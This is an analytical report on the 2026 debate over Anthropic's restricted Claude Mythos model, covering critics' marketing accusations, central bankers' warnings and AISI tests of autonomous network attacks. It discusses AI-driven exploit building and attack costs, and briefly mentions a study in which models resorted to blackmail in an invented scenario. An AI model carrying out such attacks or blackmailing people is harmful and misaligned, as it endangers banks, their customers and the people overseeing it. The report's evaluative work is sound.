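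Anthropic's closest substitute for this rate was the outside contractors' review of 198 reports. In Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he and the computer scientist David Lie called the review "impressive, but incomplete" because it doesn't show how often the unfiltered model raises a false alarm. They compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the 244-page system card gives no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate, and its one use of the word "thousands" is about something else.

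In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, published *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl is a program for transferring data that is part of practically every phone, car and server. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but after weeks of waiting he instead received a report from someone else who had run the model on curl's 176,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more, or more advanced, flaws than the AI tools he already used.

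This provides both of the comparisons Khlaaf said were missing, but for only one program. Curl is also a hard program to judge by, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone, as Stenberg himself pointed out. The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't security flaws, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg was emphatic that AI tools, including Mythos, had become far better than traditional tools at finding flaws, and that anyone with some time could now use them to do so.

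Khlaaf's objection is much weaker when applied to exploits than to counts of vulnerabilities. A working exploit proves that the underlying flaw exists, because someone can run it and see what happens. Anthropic needed a false-positive rate to support its claim of "thousands" of severe flaws, but not to support the Firefox result. Her complaint about access was mostly right on 7 April, though Anthropic had let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test the model early.

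### Whether finding flaws was ever the problem

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, doubted that the skill Anthropic was advertising, finding vulnerabilities, mattered much. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune, in remarks that many outlets repeated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). He said companies find them every day and have piles of them that they don't fix, and noted that over 99% of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement were still unpatched. He also said Mythos did little about social engineering, in which an attacker gets into a system by pretending to be somebody's boss or a colleague from IT.

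Lindner had worked in security for 25 years, and his description of the backlog is hard to dispute. His conclusion that Mythos therefore changed little is weaker. A company can tolerate a backlog of known flaws while an expert needs days or weeks to turn each one into an attack. The backlog becomes much more dangerous if a model can do that work overnight. The Fortune article also quoted Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university in St. Louis. He was worried about this and expected attackers with no coding background to have an AI agent do the work for them.

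The other main reply came from Alex Stamos, who had forecast in Platformer that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. He said criminals could then use them "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find". A company can log the requests a criminal sends to its model and block the account, but it can't do either when the model runs on the criminal's own computer.

Lindner's forecast was nearly the same. He thought China would have its own version in five or six months, and that an open-source one would follow "within a year or two". The sceptic and the supporter of Glasswing agreed that restricting Mythos would gain a few months. Stamos saw that as a reason to hurry, while Lindner argued that Mythos wouldn't stay secret for long because so many people already had access to it.

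Lindner's complaint about unfixed flaws matters for judging the April meeting. Chief executives control the budgets for repairs, so summoning them makes more sense if banks' main difficulty is fixing flaws than if it is finding them.

### "Fear-based marketing"

The phrase that caught on, "fear-based marketing", came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most reports of it, such as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, go back to a podcast interview he gave with OpenAI's president on 21 April, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces they have built a bomb and then offers to sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million,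 "but only if we pick you as a customer".

He also allowed that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate, which headlines tended to leave out. The $100 million in the joke was the value of the free use Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants, not a charge to them. The joke is closer to the truth about the period afterwards, when participants would have to pay high prices for the model.

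Altman's position was awkward because OpenAI was doing much the same thing. By 13 April it had announced a model that it, too, would keep from the general public, as Schneier (2026) noted in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. On 7 May, about two weeks after the podcast, it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A source told Axios that this model was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI may have been copying a successful marketing campaign, which was Schneier's guess about the April announcement, or its staff may have looked at their own model and reached the same conclusion as Anthropic's. Either way, Altman can't have been arguing that restricting such a model is absurd.

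David Sacks had been making a broader accusation since at least October 2025, when, as the White House's adviser on AI, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By regulatory capture he meant frightening the government into rules that only a large company can afford to follow, so that start-ups and open models drop out.

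Given that history, Sacks's reaction to Mythos was mild. On 10 April, the podcast he co-hosts, All-In (2026), discussed whether Anthropic was serious or performing a marketing stunt. According to a published summary of the episode, *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of a pattern of scaring people when it launches products. But he considered the cyber warning more legitimate than the earlier ones, because a model that writes better code should also find more bugs. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya called the affair "mostly theater", though he saw no choice but to take it seriously.

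Sacks gave two examples of the pattern. The first was the launch of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI temporarily held the model back as too dangerous. Anthropic didn't exist yet, though Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time. The second was an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Two cases, one of them from another company, are weak evidence of a pattern. GPT-2 is still a useful warning for anyone weighing such announcements, because the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

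Sacks's concession carries more weight than most opinions in this debate. He was one of Anthropic's most hostile critics and had every reason to dismiss the warning, and his argument for taking it seriously didn't depend on trusting the company.

The wider accusation came back in August, after an investor on the same podcast blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Kahn (2026) described the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training was below a certain level. He attributed the public's distrust to the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised, which he thought was a much fairer criticism than complaints about "messaging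 and marketing". Sacks answered that any agency for approving models would create queues and handicap the United States against China.

Amodei's answer works better for start-ups than for open models from large companies, which such exemptions might not cover. It also has little to do with Mythos. The capture theory would explain the April announcement only if Anthropic had used the fear to ask for regulation, but it launched a private programme with other companies instead.

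According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the investor Marc Andreessen suspected a more ordinary motive, asking whether Anthropic was holding Mythos back for security or because it didn't have enough computing power to offer it to everyone. The company had been having frequent outages and was rationing customers' use at busy times. The leaked drafts also described the model as very expensive to run, so a lack of computing power is plausibly part of the explanation. If so, Anthropic presented a shortage partly as a sacrifice, which would be a good reason to think less of its restraint but would not show that the model was harmless.

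### Schneier's middle position

Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, argued both that the announcement was publicity and that the danger was real. He opened his post of 13 April by calling the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked", and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. But he also wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict whether the big change had just happened, had happened six months earlier or would come six months later.

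These positions are consistent because Schneier thought the danger came from AI models in general. If AISLE's cheap public models could already find the flaws, Mythos was less special than Anthropic claimed, but the problem was bigger, since nobody could contain it by restricting one model. Marcus had used the same test to argue for calm. Schneier did think defenders had an advantage for now, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding one and building an attack. He expected that advantage to shrink.

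In their essay of 17 April, Schneier and Lie wrote that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and widely used open-source programs. They thought Mythos, out of the box, would probably be least able to find flaws in systems such as bespoke financial infrastructure and regional banking software. This suggests that Anthropic's best examples overstated the danger to a bank's own specialised systems. But an attacker who knew such systems well could supply the missing expertise. And because Anthropic had mostly given the model to makers of popular software, the owners of obscure systems couldn't easily use it to check them before attackers did. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and asked for independent audits and published error rates.

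Schneier had become more critical by 8 June, when he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and that there was something "fishy" about the figures in Anthropic's progress report. He objected most to being told "trust us". His complaint about the withheld data is sound, but his own flat denial would need the same data to support it.

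### Mollick's argument from worried institutions

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how companies use AI, defended the warning in a post on X on 13 April. *Ethan Mollick Defends Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI Risk Warning* (2026), an AI-written report on gentic.news, quotes parts of the post. He doubted that telling the government your product is dangerous is as good a pitch to corporate customers as "critics seem to think". He added that large organisations were taking Mythos seriously, and that they employ experts "who would rather not be worried about a new cybersecurity risk".

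The argument is circular if those experts were worried only because they had read Anthropic's announcement. Their concern would then add little evidence beyond the announcement, however many institutions shared it. The same applies to sceptics who all rely on AISLE.

Some of the institutions did have more to go on. JPMorgan and the other Glasswing partners could try the model on their own software, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. Most banks and regulators could not test it themselves, and Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before the launch, so even private information often came from the company. For most of the institutions he had in mind, Mollick's argument is therefore circular on the question of how capable Mythos was.

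Citing bankers' alarm as evidence is less circular on the question of whether banks were in danger. A bank's security staff already know how old their systems are and how long they take to install a patch. When the announcement worries them, they are combining Anthropic's claim about the model with this knowledge. Their reaction is evidence that the claim, if true, would be serious for their bank. Critics outside the banks mostly didn't have the knowledge to judge this.

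Mollick's assumption that experts would rather not be worried is doubtful, though. Swire told Scientific American that security chiefs and security companies have "a rational incentive" to point out how bad a new development could be, even if they privately expect much less harm. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations rarely suffer commercially from "predicting calamity". Security chiefs may get bigger budgets if they warn about Mythos, and may lose their jobs if they dismiss it and are then hacked.

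Mollick's better argument, which drew less attention, was that anyone who had used the latest AI coding agents would find Anthropic's claims believable. Sacks reasoned the same way, and people can check this reasoning by using tools already on sale. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, was also persuaded on the first day and titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

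### Who stood to gain

Anthropic had much to gain from looking powerful and responsible. According to Kahn, investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and by August it was preparing to go public, possibly that autumn. It's less clear that Anthropic needed to frighten people to win customers. The All-In summary puts its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by the end of March, a week before the announcement, and attributes the growth mainly to its tools for coding and office work. Mythos may have helped Anthropic more with investors and officials than with sales.

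Anthropic's critics had interests as well. Altman was competing with Anthropic for customers and press attention. Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors, and Sacks had spent months fighting Anthropic over regulation. AISLE sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if people believe that a cheap model with the right software around it can match Mythos.

Security companies could profit from either view. Stamos was chief product officer of a security firm, Corridor, when he called Glasswing necessary. Cisco, whose security chief said there was "no going back", sells security products and was a Glasswing partner. Tenable, a security vendor that also took part, reported in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that "the real power comes not from the model alone" but from combining it with purpose-built software and human experts, both of which Tenable has. One would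 expect Tenable to publish that finding, but that doesn't make it wrong, and Schneier and Lie's worry about false alarms gives it some support.

Khlaaf and Stenberg had less money at stake. Khlaaf's institute is critical of the AI industry, which may make her more sceptical. Stenberg's project received the scan for free, and he thanked Anthropic for it in the same post where he called the hype marketing.

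### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose an official in early April thought there was an even chance that an AI model this dangerous existed. If Anthropic would certainly announce a real danger but would announce a false one only one time in ten, the announcement should raise the official's estimate to about 91%. If fear is so good for sales that Anthropic would announce a false danger eight times in ten, the same announcement should raise the estimate to only about 56%.

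The commercial motive removes most of the announcement's value as evidence, but it doesn't lower the estimated probability that the danger is real below 50%. That would require Anthropic to be more likely to raise the alarm over a false danger than over a real one, which none of these critics argued. A proven motive therefore leaves people about as uncertain as they were before the announcement, and they need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

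Newport's advice was to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. That is sensible for claims that only Anthropic could vouch for, but some of the April announcement had other support. OpenBSD's developers had patched the 27-year-old flaw, which is strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic had also published cryptographic fingerprints of findings it was keeping secret, so that others could check them once they were released. This evidence shows that Mythos could sometimes do remarkable things, or at least that Anthropic was willing to have its claims checked. But the public had little beyond the company's word on what a bank most needed to know: how often Mythos could do such things, how many false alarms it raised, and how well it would perform against a defended network.

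Officials who took Newport's advice would still have had to decide what to do in the meantime. Discounting a claim leaves open the possibility that it's true, and by Stamos's and Lindner's estimates, officials had about six months before someone else had a similar model.

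## Why central bankers and finance officials called the threat urgent

Finance officials began talking about Mythos in public when nearly all the evidence still came from Anthropic. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke at Columbia University in New York. He said the war in the Gulf might have seemed the latest challenge until it emerged that Anthropic may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, so other officials were likely to take notice.

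City AM's *Bank of England* overstated his remark by taking it to mean that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war did. He was talking about which shock had come last, he said "may", and he told the audience that much about the danger to banks was still unknown. He also remembered waking up to the news "last Friday", 10 April. Anthropic had announced the model three days earlier, but reports of the April meeting were spreading that Friday, so the American officials' alarm may have caught his attention more than the announcement did.

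By July, officials had turned such remarks into a written case. None of them set it out in exactly this form, but their speeches and reports add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Banks rely on the same software and suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once.
2. Attackers using AI may exploit a flaw within hours, while banks may need weeks to patch it.
3. Other developers, and eventually criminals, will soon have models as capable as Mythos.
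4. If several banks stop working, customers and lenders may lose confidence, and a technical failure becomes a financial one.
5. Warning banks early costs little.

The conclusion is that authorities should warn banks, and banks should start preparing, before anyone knows exactly how capable Mythos is.

### One flaw in many banks

The fullest account of the danger from shared software is a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worried more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Banks, exchanges and payment systems run on the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source programs, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these can quickly use it against many firms.

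Regulators care so much about shared suppliers because they make it far more likely that many banks will fail at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten banks have one in the same month is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten depend on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the chance is one in a hundred. Real banks lie somewhere in between, and regulators often don't know where, because they have few standard ways to measure which suppliers banks share.

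Past failures that spread without AI or an attack support this premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted firms that used its software, as the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden recalled in a June speech (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Adrian and colleagues pointed to an outage in the euro area's main payment services in February 2025 and a similar problem at the Bank of England in 2023.

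In the July *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that a bank's repairs to its own systems "can only go so far", because the flaw may be in a supplier's system.

One objection, suggested by Schneier and Lie in April, is that the software most specific to banks is also the hardest for a model to attack. In May, the IMF agreed in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that closed, industry-specific software is a harder target than open-source code, but expected this protection to weaken quickly. In their June note, Adrian and colleagues were less reassuring about old systems. Some are written in outdated programming languages that few human attackers can read, but a model may be able to.

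### Hours to attack, weeks to patch

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, describes patching as a long series of steps. A bank's staff must check that a reported vulnerability is real, judge how serious it is, work out which of its systems contain it, find the right team, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything. An attacker can skip most of these steps and, as Breeden noted, can learn about the flaw from the fix.

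Adrian and colleagues supported the claim about speed with figures from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against intruders. The average time an intruder needed to move from the first compromised machine to others in the network had fallen by 65% in a year, to 29 minutes. That is alarming, but it measures how fast intruders move after a break-in, not how quickly someone can build an exploit. The time between a vulnerability's publication and its first known use in an attack is more relevant. According to Adrian and colleagues' data, it had shortened markedly since 2018, mostly before Mythos existed.

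*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) is a July bulletin by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a forum. It gives the economists' own views, not necessarily those of the BIS. Its main argument is that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes searching for weaknesses cheaper for both sides can therefore still help the attacker more.

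They estimated that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens and would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos. The estimate is reasonable, since at Anthropic's prices that many tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500, depending on how many the model generates. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and cheap ones such as DeepSeek perhaps $50 to $100.

However, these prices are per attempt, and a criminal cares about the price per success. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, a successful attack costs ten times as much. If a cheap model never completes the attack, the $50 is wasted. The economists showed that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over a simulated network in some attempts, but gave no such result for the cheapest models. Their lowest figure is therefore a poor guide to what an attack on a bank would cost in 2026, though it suggests how far the price could fall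 once cheap models improve.

Aldasoro and colleagues also looked for signs of change in public data. Researchers published about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost twenty a day from 1 April to 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic's announcement. (The Bank of England reported 423 fixes in one month, about twenty times the normal rate. Its multiple is presumably higher because it compared with an earlier, quieter period.) The economists warned that the count of vulnerabilities also grows with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws. Defenders know about published vulnerabilities, so these figures are better evidence of a heavier workload for banks than of a greater threat from attackers.

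Officials disagreed about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The IMF said without qualification in May that attackers did. Aldasoro and colleagues said only that costs "may favour attackers", and the Bank of England thought defenders might, for now, find the best models easier to use, because developers restricted access to them. The IMF's claim went further than the evidence, but the case for urgency doesn't depend on it, because a bank that takes weeks to patch is vulnerable under any of these views.

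### How soon others would have such a model

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 27 April that she expected other tools like Mythos "to be released in the coming weeks and months" (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). Aldasoro and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of Mythos, passed 71.4% of the hardest tasks in a British government test, compared with 68.6% for Mythos.

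OpenAI still controlled access to its model, so Bailey and his colleagues worried more about open-weight models. The Bank of England cited evidence that these might be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that their safeguards are often easy to remove. It added that an open model can be dangerous without fully catching up, because criminals can run it cheaply and as often as they like.

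The prediction about timing resembles those Stamos and Lindner made in April. It depends least on Anthropic's honesty, because others would copy Mythos if it was as good as Anthropic said and would have less catching up to do if it wasn't.

The Bank of Spain's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) noted that the information about Mythos came only from Anthropic and that publishing it might partly be "commercial positioning". The UK's AI Security Institute did, however, publish its first test results on 13 April. The bank's whole case was that even if Mythos proved no better than its rivals, it would still be another step in the steady improvement of tools available to both legitimate users and criminals.

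This is a good answer to Marcus and the other critics who called the model's progress incremental, because a bank's defences can fall behind gradually as well as suddenly, but it is a weaker argument for urgency. If Mythos was an ordinary step, banks needed to speed up their patching about as much in April 2026 as in January, and it is harder to explain why anyone had to call in chief executives that week. The Bank of Spain seems to have accepted this. It wanted banks to use a "limited window" to prepare, but found no evidence of an immediate threat to the system.

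### From a technical failure to a financial one

A bank that cannot send payments for a day can harm companies and other banks even if it has plenty of money. Companies waiting for the payments run short of cash, and lenders who can't tell whether the bank has been hacked or is insolvent stop lending to it. The bank then sells assets to raise money, which pushes down the prices of assets that other banks also hold. The IMF described roughly this sequence in May, and Bessent was reportedly worried about an outage in payment networks as well.

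Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, focused on this danger in a speech in Venice in June. According to The Next Web (2026), she thought the financial instability that AI could cause was a bigger risk than the technology itself, and she compared the cooperation she wanted between governments to nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

The Bank of Spain was more specific about when cyberattacks would endanger the whole financial system. It argued that they would have to be simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and would have to hit several banks or a supplier that many of them use. It also cited research in which cyberattacks on banks led customers to move money elsewhere, sometimes to banks that only seemed safer. Most of the evidence concerns single banks. Cyberattacks could plausibly cause a general panic, but that is largely untested.

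In July the Bank of England added a way that AI could cause disruption without an attacker. If models find vulnerabilities much faster, banks and suppliers must install fixes much faster, and some of the fixes will cause outages. If one update in a thousand took down an important service, a bank that installed 2,000 updates a year could expect two such outages. If it had to install 10,000, it could expect ten, or more if it also tested them less carefully. The security company Palo Alto Networks had reported 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, up from a usual monthly total of fewer than five, and AI models scanning its code had found most of them. Bailey told a House of Lords committee that everyone was "facing a large amount of patching", according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*.

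This is one of the more original parts of the official case, and sceptics who thought defenders would benefit most from Mythos said little about it. The problem grows as the model becomes more useful for finding flaws.

### What Canada's regulator told banks in private

Most of the officials' statements were for the public, which leaves open whether they spoke differently to the banks. In July, Reuters reported one private warning, which it had obtained under Canada's access-to-information law. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, Canada's banking regulator, had emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers on 29 April to warn that advanced models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos, significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" (Reuters, *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks*).

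Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, found it unusual that a regulator had named a product. The rest of the readable text in the regulator's email is undramatic. The regulator said it was building on its existing guidance and offering "sound practices" for finding and fixing problems faster. The detailed recommendations are still secret because the government blacked them out before releasing the email.

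The email suggests that the public concern was sincere, since the regulator gave specialists the same warning in private. It is weaker evidence about the model, because nothing in the readable text indicates that the regulator had tested Mythos or knew more than Anthropic had announced.

It also shows that the first response required little. The regulator sent advice based on rules that banks already had to follow. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury did much the same in May, issuing a joint statement of practical steps. Bowman called the April meeting "extremely beneficial" for protecting the banking system. None of them published an estimate of what the warnings cost, but they can't have required much more than the time of the people who gave and received them.

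### From dread to daily risk management

Officials who accepted similar premises described the threat very differently. At the IMF's spring meetings in Washington in mid-April, Bailey called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared it with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that the Gulf war had closed. He told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that everyone knew where the strait was and how large it was, whereas Mythos was "the unknown, unknown". In June, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, said that AI of this class "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web.

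Champagne's comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the danger was large, because an unknown danger may turn out to be small.

Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, who spoke for Germany's banking association, was the calmest. He said on 20 April that Mythos was "certainly not something that leads to panic or alarm bells ringing on our side", but that banks had to consider it in their daily risk management (Bloomberg, 2026, *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says*). *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, published by teiss, gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he said that every bank was trying to get access to the model and that he thought Anthropic was right to limit access for the time being. His association had also set up a group to advise smaller banks.

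Two days later, after a single meeting, a group of British financial institutions convened by the Bank of England, itself a member, announced that the industry was "prepared" (Bloomberg, 2026, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*). By July the Bank of England was asking whether banks' ability to recover from an attack was still adequate, which suggests limited confidence in the April assessment.

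Some of the difference in tone comes from the speakers' jobs. A bank's chief executive who admits to alarm may lose depositors, while the head of an international institution who wants governments to cooperate has an incentive to express it. In substance, Sewing and Bailey were close, since both thought banks should prepare and neither said an attack was imminent. Georgieva's remark, the outlier, concerns what someone could conceivably do with such a model, and the IMF's own written work is much more careful.

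### Which premises rest on Anthropic's word

Even if Anthropic had never existed, banks would still share suppliers and customers could still lose confidence in them. Before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents to a Bank of England survey put cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. Slow patching also predates those models.

This strengthens the official case, but if the premises were already true in March, they can't explain why officials became alarmed in April. Something must have changed, and in early April the main evidence of a change was Anthropic's account of its own model. The general case for stronger defences therefore barely depends on Anthropic, while the case for acting at that moment depended on it heavily at first, and much less once outsiders had run tests and OpenAI had a comparable model.

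Officials varied in how carefully they attributed Anthropic's claims. The Bank of Spain repeatedly used "according to its developer" and "reportedly", and Bailey wrote in his letter that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Others repeated the company's claims as fact, but this does not independently confirm them. In May, the IMF wrote that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, even when used by non-experts. Adrian and colleagues repeated the claim of "thousands" of severe zero-days, though they treated Mythos as an illustration and not as the only reason for concern.

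Bailey also acknowledged that success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank, and that models still seemed to have trouble working persistently without anyone noticing. But he doubted that these limits would last.

### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

A small chance of a disaster can justify inexpensive precautions, such as phone calls, without justifying a new computer system. Suppose an outage across several large banks would cost £10 billion. If preparation reduces the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth up to £10 million a year, which would pay for many meetings, emails and exercises. Spending £1 billion a year would make sense only if it cut the chance by at least ten percentage points.

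Officials were considering some expensive measures. Breeden asked whether large banks should be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines, or have completely separate backup systems. She also raised the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions during an outage, as Ukrainian banks had arranged to do in wartime. The IMF recommended dividing networks into isolated sections so that an intruder can't move between them, and conceded that such controls are "often costly and complex". The Bank of England had already found that the cost of cyber defences could be a significant barrier to growth for small firms.

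The five premises don't show whether these measures are worth the money, because that depends on how likely a severe attack is and how much each measure would help. The Bank of England described good, middling and bad scenarios but didn't say how probable each was. That was honest, given how little anyone knew, and Breeden was careful to present her ideas as questions. Still, a regulator would need more quantitative estimates before ordering banks to rebuild their systems.

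Two arguments partly support higher spending. Backup systems also help in outages unrelated to AI, such as the one CrowdStrike caused, so the danger from Mythos doesn't have to justify their full cost. Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that a bank that finds a flaw in shared software bears the cost of the search, while every other user gets part of the benefit. Each bank will therefore search less than it should, which gives governments a reason to organise and perhaps pay for joint searches.

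Officials who shared the concern about Mythos disagreed about what to do next. In her speech, Bowman called for simpler guidance that would not stop banks adopting new AI tools, and she noted that the Fed and two other agencies had just excluded generative AI from their rules on financial models. The same concern led British officials to consider asking more of banks.

Controls on the models themselves would go further. On 31 August Bailey wrote to the G20 governments that the safe release of such models around the world should be a priority, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). But restricting a model also keeps a useful tool from the people defending banks. In the spring, the Bank of Spain had already complained that only American firms had been invited into Project Glasswing, and it wanted access for others. Officials who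 believe that one flaw can spread across borders will find it hard to justify letting only some countries' banks look for it.

### Whether the alarm could itself do damage

Officials who talk about the destruction of the financial system could help cause it if customers move their money because a bank merely seems unsafe. The Bank of Spain, which had cited the research on such withdrawals, concluded that people should avoid "alarmist interpretations".

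In July, Bailey responded to a Daily Mail commentator who had written that the Bank of England's own cyber defences were unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed that the threat from AI was serious, but called the claim about the Bank's defences "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He would not discuss the defences in detail for security reasons, so he could offer readers little proof.

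A warning that all banks face more capable hackers gives depositors little reason to prefer one bank to another, whereas a claim that a particular bank is weak gives them a reason to leave it and may also attract attackers. Most of the officials' warnings were general, and there is little sign that they frightened anyone into withdrawing money. Three months after the alarm began, the Bank of England still described British banks as having high levels of liquidity, meaning cash and assets they can quickly turn into cash. This is only weak evidence that general warnings are safe, because depositors had not yet seen a serious AI-assisted attack on a large bank and might react differently to the warnings after one.

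Keeping the warnings private also carries a risk. Bessent and Powell met the bankers behind closed doors, and when the news leaked, the public learned that the meeting was urgent but not what the officials thought banks should do. Canada's regulator did not publish a bulletin on AI risks until 13 July, after Reuters had sent it questions. *Managing The AI Risks In The Financial Sector* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that the bulletin names no model. The bulletin consists largely of practical advice, and the regulator could probably have published something like it in April without frightening anybody.

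## What outside tests showed about the model, April to July 2026

The officials' case for acting in early April depended on Anthropic's account of its own model, and outsiders began checking that account within a week. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first measurements on 13 April. By the end of July, two governments, a university, several software makers and an independent research group had all published results. The results established more about Mythos's ability to build exploits than about its ability to find vulnerabilities, and very little about how it would do against a well-defended network, which is what a large bank would most like to know.

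### Simulated attacks on a company network

AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise that AISI rates as expert level. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at these expert-level exercises 73% of the time.

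Exercises like these test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to get dozens of steps right across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

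The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. A systemically important bank presumably has a well-defended network, though some of its suppliers may have small, weakly defended ones.

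Both camps could quote this result accurately. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that AISI had confirmed the model could carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* stressed that the model had finished the attack only three times in ten and that AISI couldn't say how likely it was to succeed against good defences. No earlier model had run a whole attack without help, but nobody was defending the network in this test.

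How alarming a three-in-ten success rate is depends partly on whether the attacker can try again. Five independent tries would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But in a company with a security team, the first failure may alert the defenders and end the attack. AISI's network had no defenders to alert, so its result doesn't show how much they would have helped.

The April figures also turned out to be too low. On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of system that controls machinery. In April, one month earlier, the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that system, and Quinn had considered the failure a useful reality check.

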